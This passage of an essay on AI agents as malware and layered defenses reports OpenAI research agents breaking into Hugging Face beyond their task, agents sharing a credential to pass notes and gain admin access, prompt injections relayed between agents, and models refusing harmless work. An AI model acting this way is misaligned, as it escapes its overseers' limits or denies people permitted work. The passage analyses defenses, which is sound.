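OpenAI's agents are the hardest case to classify. OpenAI meant them to attack practice programs in an authorized test, and METR found no sign that they set out to harm Hugging Face. They were therefore not malware under the usual reading of a definition based on intent. But NIST's most common definition requires only that somebody intend the unauthorized process, and some agents wrote that they knew the attack was outside the scope of their task before they joined it. If a model's reasoning can amount to an intention, those agents may meet NIST's definition.

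These definitions presumably refer to human intentions, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a model has any. For this case, I think the definition by effect is more useful. Hugging Face had unauthorized software running on its servers and had to remove it, whatever OpenAI or the agents intended. Still, calling the agents malware without adding that no person had planned the attack would be misleading, because that fact matters for deciding who is responsible and how to prevent another attack.

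The administrator's script is a useful check on both definitions. Suppose it runs every night with full control of a company's servers, searches them all for old files, and deletes what it finds without asking anyone. It has more power than most agents, and its operations would look alarming in a list, but it isn't malware because the company has authorized them. If a mistake makes it delete the customer database, a strict definition based on effects might count it as malware, which is a good reason not to rely on effects alone.

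If the administrator is about to be fired and changes the script to delete the customer database a week later, the script becomes malware by either definition once it runs, even though it has the same rights as before and the administrator had permission to edit it. An agent with access to those servers could make the same change in a few seconds, and its tool calls might look identical whether it was correcting an error for the company or helping the administrator take revenge.

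## What limits the damage

An access check can't tell an administrator's correction from an administrator's revenge, so most defenses don't try to judge intentions. They limit what an agent can reach, keep strangers' text away from its decisions, or help people notice and stop it. Which defenses are available depends on who runs the agent, because a company can put its own agents in a sandbox but not an attacker's:

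| Defense | Hijacked agent | Attacker's own agent | Agent with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rights, short-lived credentials | Limits the harm | Limits what stolen credentials open | Limits the harm |
| Confined files and network | Limits the harm | Can't confine the attacker's machine | Limits the harm |
| Separating reading from acting | Blocks many hijackings | No effect | Little effect |
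| Human approval | May stop an action | No effect | May stop an action |
| Records and detection | May reveal it | May reveal it | May reveal it |
| Network segmentation and patching | Slows its spread | May keep it out | Slows its spread |
| Refusals and account bans | May stop an action | Only on the provider's own service | May stop an action |

### Narrow rights and short-lived credentials

Least privilege limits what a supplier can do by hijacking the invoice agent. The agent can still write a false summary, but it can't email the payroll or delete the archive. The limits also work when there is no attacker, because the operating system applies them regardless of why the agent makes a request.

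Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured how much such limits contribute. They generated sets of 2,000 artificial requests, roughly half of them malicious, and added one layer of checks at a time. These are the averages over ten sets:

| Checks in force | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each role may use only certain tools and data | 70.5% | 0% |
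| Also, no access to other organizations' data | 74.3% | 0% |
| Also, trust rules and a risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Also, checks for forged credentials and altered software | 77.5% | 4.3% |

Simple permission rules stopped most of the attacks, and the more elaborate layers added little. But the researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, and they did not test a live model. They also counted a request as legitimate only if it was within the role's limits, so the first layer could not wrongly refuse a legitimate request. In the main set, 47% of prompt injections succeeded even with every check on, because the agent's role allowed the requested actions.

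Credentials also need limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there. In Ali and colleagues' design, the agent never holds the credentials for its tools. It proposes an action, and a separate program adds the credential only if it approves the action. This prevents the agent from leaking those credentials, but the owner has to route every tool through that program, and the design doesn't protect a key that someone left in a file.

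Credentials that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them. The attacker Sysdig recorded in May waited 48 minutes before using two stolen cloud credentials. A half-hour expiry would have made them useless by then, although an attacker who still had access might have stolen new ones.

Shared credentials increase the damage agents can do. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the internal package store. Agents used it to leave one another notes, and later exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the outage in early July.

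### Confining files and network

A sandbox can stop an attack that completely fools the model, as OpenClaw's sandbox did with the worm that spread through messages. A sandbox's weak points are the connections it has to allow. OpenAI had tested the sandbox around its agents, but the package store the agents could reach from inside it had undiscovered flaws.

Allowed connections can also carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send sensitive data out in a plausible message. Network rules usually don't prevent this because they restrict where a message can go rather than what it can contain.

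OpenAI's first repair in July did not hold. After discovering the break-in at Hugging Face, the company ran each research workload in its own small virtual machine, initially denied all outgoing connections, and removed the package store from that environment. It is now building isolation meant to stop one compromised service from opening a path to the internet or other internal networks, and it continuously uses its own models to attack these barriers.

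These measures delayed research considerably. In late August, some workloads were only slowly resuming, and OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company has not published results showing how well the new barriers hold.

### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Filters against prompt injection have failed under determined testing. A more reliable approach is to design the system so that hostile text can do little damage even if a model acts on it.

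Simon Willison proposed one such design in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, as in "display summary 1", without seeing their contents.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. A hidden instruction can change an answer that the quarantined model returns, such as an email address, even though it can't make the privileged model call a new tool. Their system, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), also records where each piece of data came from. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls it the first credible defense he had seen that doesn't just add more AI.

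Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to email Dana the total of last month's invoices, and says that Dana's address is in the accountants' latest message. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program. The program fetches the invoices, gets their total, fetches the message, gets Dana's address from it and sends an email.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and fetches the documents. The privileged model never sees them.
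3. The quarantined model reads the documents and returns the total and the address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags, so it marks the address as coming from an outside message.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the recipient must be a known contact. If the address is unknown, it can ask the bookkeeper.

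An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step to this program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model opened the invoice. If the instruction replaces Dana's address with the supplier's, the policy can catch the change. But the invoice could still cause the quarantined model to report a false total. The email would go to Dana as planned, and a policy that checks only the recipient would allow it.

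Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long job may run almost to the end before breaking a rule. Their extension checks the whole program in advance and can send it back to the model for repair. For example, it can reject a plan to disconnect a computer if the plan has no approval step. It sometimes rejects safe plans too, because it simplifies how loops behave.

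### How CaMeL performed in tests

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether CaMeL still works when agents give one another tasks. They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that contains hostile instructions. Each model faced 949 combinations of a task and an attack, and this share of the attacks succeeded:

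| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL inside each agent all exploited the same gap. In a separate demonstration, one agent read job applications from a database, a coordinator had them summarized, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. A planted instruction passed through the first two agents without changing their programs, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, so in addition to sending the summary, it emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

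Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and data. The privileged model that receives the message sees only the instruction. The data travels separately with its tags, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool's output.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a system is safe, because the attacks were a fixed set and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no protection. CaMeL's zeros are more trustworthy than GPT-5.5's because CaMeL's structure explains them. But the researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so their results show only that it stops hostile text from adding actions. They don't show that it stops such text from corrupting the data in a permitted action.

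*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) used computer-checked proofs to examine tags like CaMeL's. In one example, the tags kept private notes from leaving, no matter how the quarantined model behaved. But an attacker who could see the contents of a refused request could still learn something about the notes.

Tags that track only data can also miss information that a decision reveals. Suppose a program emails a supplier only if the payroll exceeds a certain amount. The email contains no payroll figures, but the supplier can infer from its arrival that the payroll is above that amount. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but the proofs don't cover that mode.

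### The Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a new kind of agent framework. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead offers a rule that developers can apply to almost any agent. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

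If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but broadened it to include actions that change things. The rule therefore covers the supplier's command on the order server, which does damage without sending out any data.

An email assistant normally has all three properties. Its developer could remove the first by letting it read messages only from trusted senders, remove the second by giving it no access to private data, or limit the third by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

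As with the trifecta, the bookkeeping firm has to apply the rule to its connected agents as a group, or payroll data can still leak.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, or against users who approve requests blindly. If taken strictly, the rule is also more demanding than it looks, because even the simple invoice task has all three properties. The agent reads suppliers' text, opens a private folder and writes a file. Meta gives examples of the rule but no measurements of how many attacks it prevents.

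### Human approval

The Rule of Two and CaMeL both rely on a person to decide when automatic rules can't. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggested that this person may not be paying attention, and CaMeL's developers also warned about fatigue from constant requests.

Asking for human approval less often may help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared two agents, Prudentia and FIDES, that track data and ask for approval only when an action would break a policy. Prudentia also takes the policies into account when it plans. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. Prudentia needed less human approval, scoring 19.2 on the paper's measure compared with 36.8 for FIDES.

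Planning around the rules roughly halved the burden, with little reduction in completed tasks. The figures don't show whether people make better decisions when they get fewer requests. That seems likely, especially if each request explains what is unusual, such as a recipient whose address came from an outside message.

### Records and detection

Someone also has to notice when the other defenses fail. Chris Krebs, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) during the first Trump administration, told Axios that security leaders should know whether they can spot an AI operating in their network and whether they can shut it down fast.

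OpenAI did not stop the ExploitGym test in response to an alert in June. The company had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but was not running the monitor on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is encouraging but somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

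OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. It expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could issue nearly 1,300 commands in 30 minutes at the median pace that Unit 42 measured, 1.4 seconds between commands. OpenAI says it eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

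A victim can't read the reasoning of an attacker's agent, so it has to rely on traces in its own systems. After the break-in, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company also tightened the rules on what can run on its servers.

### Network segmentation and patching

Segmentation means dividing a network so that a program on one machine can't contact all the others. It limits any intruder, and agents make it more valuable because they can try many routes quickly. The Toronto worm ran on an undivided network of 33 machines. Splitting it into three sealed groups of 11 would have confined a worm that started in one group to at most 11 machines. Real groups have to exchange some data, so the protection is rarely that complete. The Toronto researchers did not measure how much segmentation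 would have helped.

Patching removes known flaws, which is often enough. Together with sensible settings, it stopped the hacker's agent that Unit 42 studied. It doesn't help against unknown flaws, such as the ones OpenAI's agents found. OpenAI still concludes that traditional defenses, including least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication, are as vital as ever. It adds that companies need to test their defenses continuously, because a series of harmless-looking changes can open a gap.

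### Refusals and account bans

The company that supplies a model can refuse requests or ban customers. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks some activity in real time on its most capable models, including attempts to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Some requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, and Anthropic handles the riskier ones through a program that verifies security professionals.

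Companies can't apply these measures to an open-weight model on an attacker's own machine, so an attacker banned by one company can switch to such a model. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned, so it catches many people, but that number doesn't measure how many attacks the bans prevented.

Refusals also interfere with legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to analyze more than 17,000 records of the break-in, safeguards on American models blocked the work, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, so it may refuse much less often in ordinary use.

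Developers can also train models to stop when they should. OpenAI is rewarding its models for reporting that a task is broken or impossible, and is training them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. This training addresses two causes of the Hugging Face break-in, but the company hasn't yet published figures on how well it works.

### When two checks miss the same cases

Every defense sometimes fails, so security specialists recommend using several. A second defense is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

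Suppose a company runs two checks on its agents' actions, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first check misses 100. If the second check fails independently of the first, it catches 90 of those 100 and 10 get through. If both checks miss the same actions, all 100 get through and the second check adds no protection. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, 50 get through.

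The share that gets past both checks is

first check's miss rate × second check's miss rate on the actions the first one missed

A company that knows only that each of two checks is 90% effective can't calculate how effective they are together. It should probably not assume that they fail independently if both are similar models reading the same conversation. An attacker will also look for actions that pass both.

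False alarms accumulate too. If each check wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, the two together block between 5% and 10%.

In tests by Ali and colleagues, one check looked for forged or transferred credentials, and another looked for signs that someone had altered the software that would carry out the request. In the main test, either check would have been enough. Both caught the same eight malicious requests that other rules had missed, because every bad credential came with altered software. The researchers then varied the two faults separately. Across ten sets, the first check caught 61 of 92 requests, the second caught 58, and together they caught all 92. The test's design guaranteed that combined score, because every request had at least one of the two faults.

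OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own incident and calls for several overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once.

### Protections at five stages

*Taming OpenClaw*, the study with the agent that made its own machine inaccessible, also proposes a set of layered defenses. Deng and colleagues divide an agent's work into five stages and put protections at each:

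| Stage | What can go wrong | Proposed protections |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Malicious add-ons, leaked keys, unsafe settings | Inspect add-ons, verify their source and check the settings |
| Input | Hidden instructions, dangerous files | Rank text by authority and screen it |
| Reasoning | False memories, gradual drift from the task | Check new memories and keep copies to restore |
| Decision | A plan that departs from what the user wanted | Test the plan against fixed rules and have a second model review it |
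| Execution | Harmful commands, theft, spread to other machines | Confine the agent, watch for suspicious sequences and undo damage |

For irreversible actions, the last stage also includes approval by a person, who would see where the request came from and how risky it is.

The scheme is useful mainly because it follows an attack over time. A sandbox can't repair a false memory the agent saved last week, and screening emails carefully doesn't protect against an add-on that was malicious from the start.

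The layers overlap less than the design suggests. The researchers list 15 threats and mark which layers address each one. Ten of them, including prompt injection, memory poisoning and data theft, have only one layer. This count somewhat understates the protection, because an injection that gets past the input screen may still fail when the agent tries to run a command. But the researchers tested attacks on OpenClaw and did not test the complete set of defenses, so nobody knows how many attacks the five layers would stop together.

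### Official guidance

On May 1, 2026, CISA and the US National Security Agency published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed lists the document's five areas of risk as privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure and accountability.

Under the guidance, organizations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They should also prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature, according to TinyFish's quotation of it. Reversibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. A backup that an agent has no permission to change would not have kept July's ransomware agent out, but it could have been used to restore the deleted databases.

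OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. Its guidance covers an agent's identity, tools, memory and autonomy separately.

### The cost of strict limits

The main objection to these defenses is that they make agents much less useful. Several studies have measured the loss of usefulness, and in some it is large.

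Girrens and Wang (2026) built *SPA*, an agent that plans everything in advance and blocks untrusted data from influencing important actions. On AgentDojo, these data restrictions cut the success rate of attacks to zero, but they also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53% to 29%. On a version of the benchmark in which agents reuse earlier results, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

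Most of the loss came from legitimate tasks that depend on outside information. If a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay an invoice, the agent has to take the account number from the invoice, which a stranger wrote. A rule that forbids strangers' text from affecting payments prevents fraud but also blocks legitimate payments like this one.

Ali and colleagues' risk score shows how the price rises as the limits tighten. They blocked every request above a chosen score, and lowered that score in steps:

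| Highest score allowed | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking lose even more flexibility, because they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the model plan for many possible screens in advance. The best models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, and a fake button could still steer an agent onto a harmful path its plan already allowed.

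CaMeL reduces performance less in stronger models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on a benchmark of professional tasks, putting CaMeL inside each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Extending the protection across agents lowered those two models' success rates by less than one additional point.

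Modest rules can also limit damage with little disruption to ordinary work. Ali and colleagues tested two on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent could send things only to destinations named by the user or listed in the organization's directory, and could take risky actions, such as deleting files, only if the user's request mentioned them. These rules blocked 88.9% of the attacks that the researchers could judge and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. However, they replayed recorded actions instead of running live agents, and more than a third of the attacks couldn't be judged that way. The rules also missed attacks that misused a permitted destination, such as sending a malicious link to a real colleague.

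I think the objection holds against strict rules for every task, but is much weaker against rules that apply only to the riskiest step. The bookkeeper could let the agent pay accounts the firm has paid before and require approval for any new account number. Most payments would then go through without interruption. The bookkeeper would have to approve payment of a forged invoice with a new account number, but the agent could still pay an inflated bill from a regular supplier without approval.
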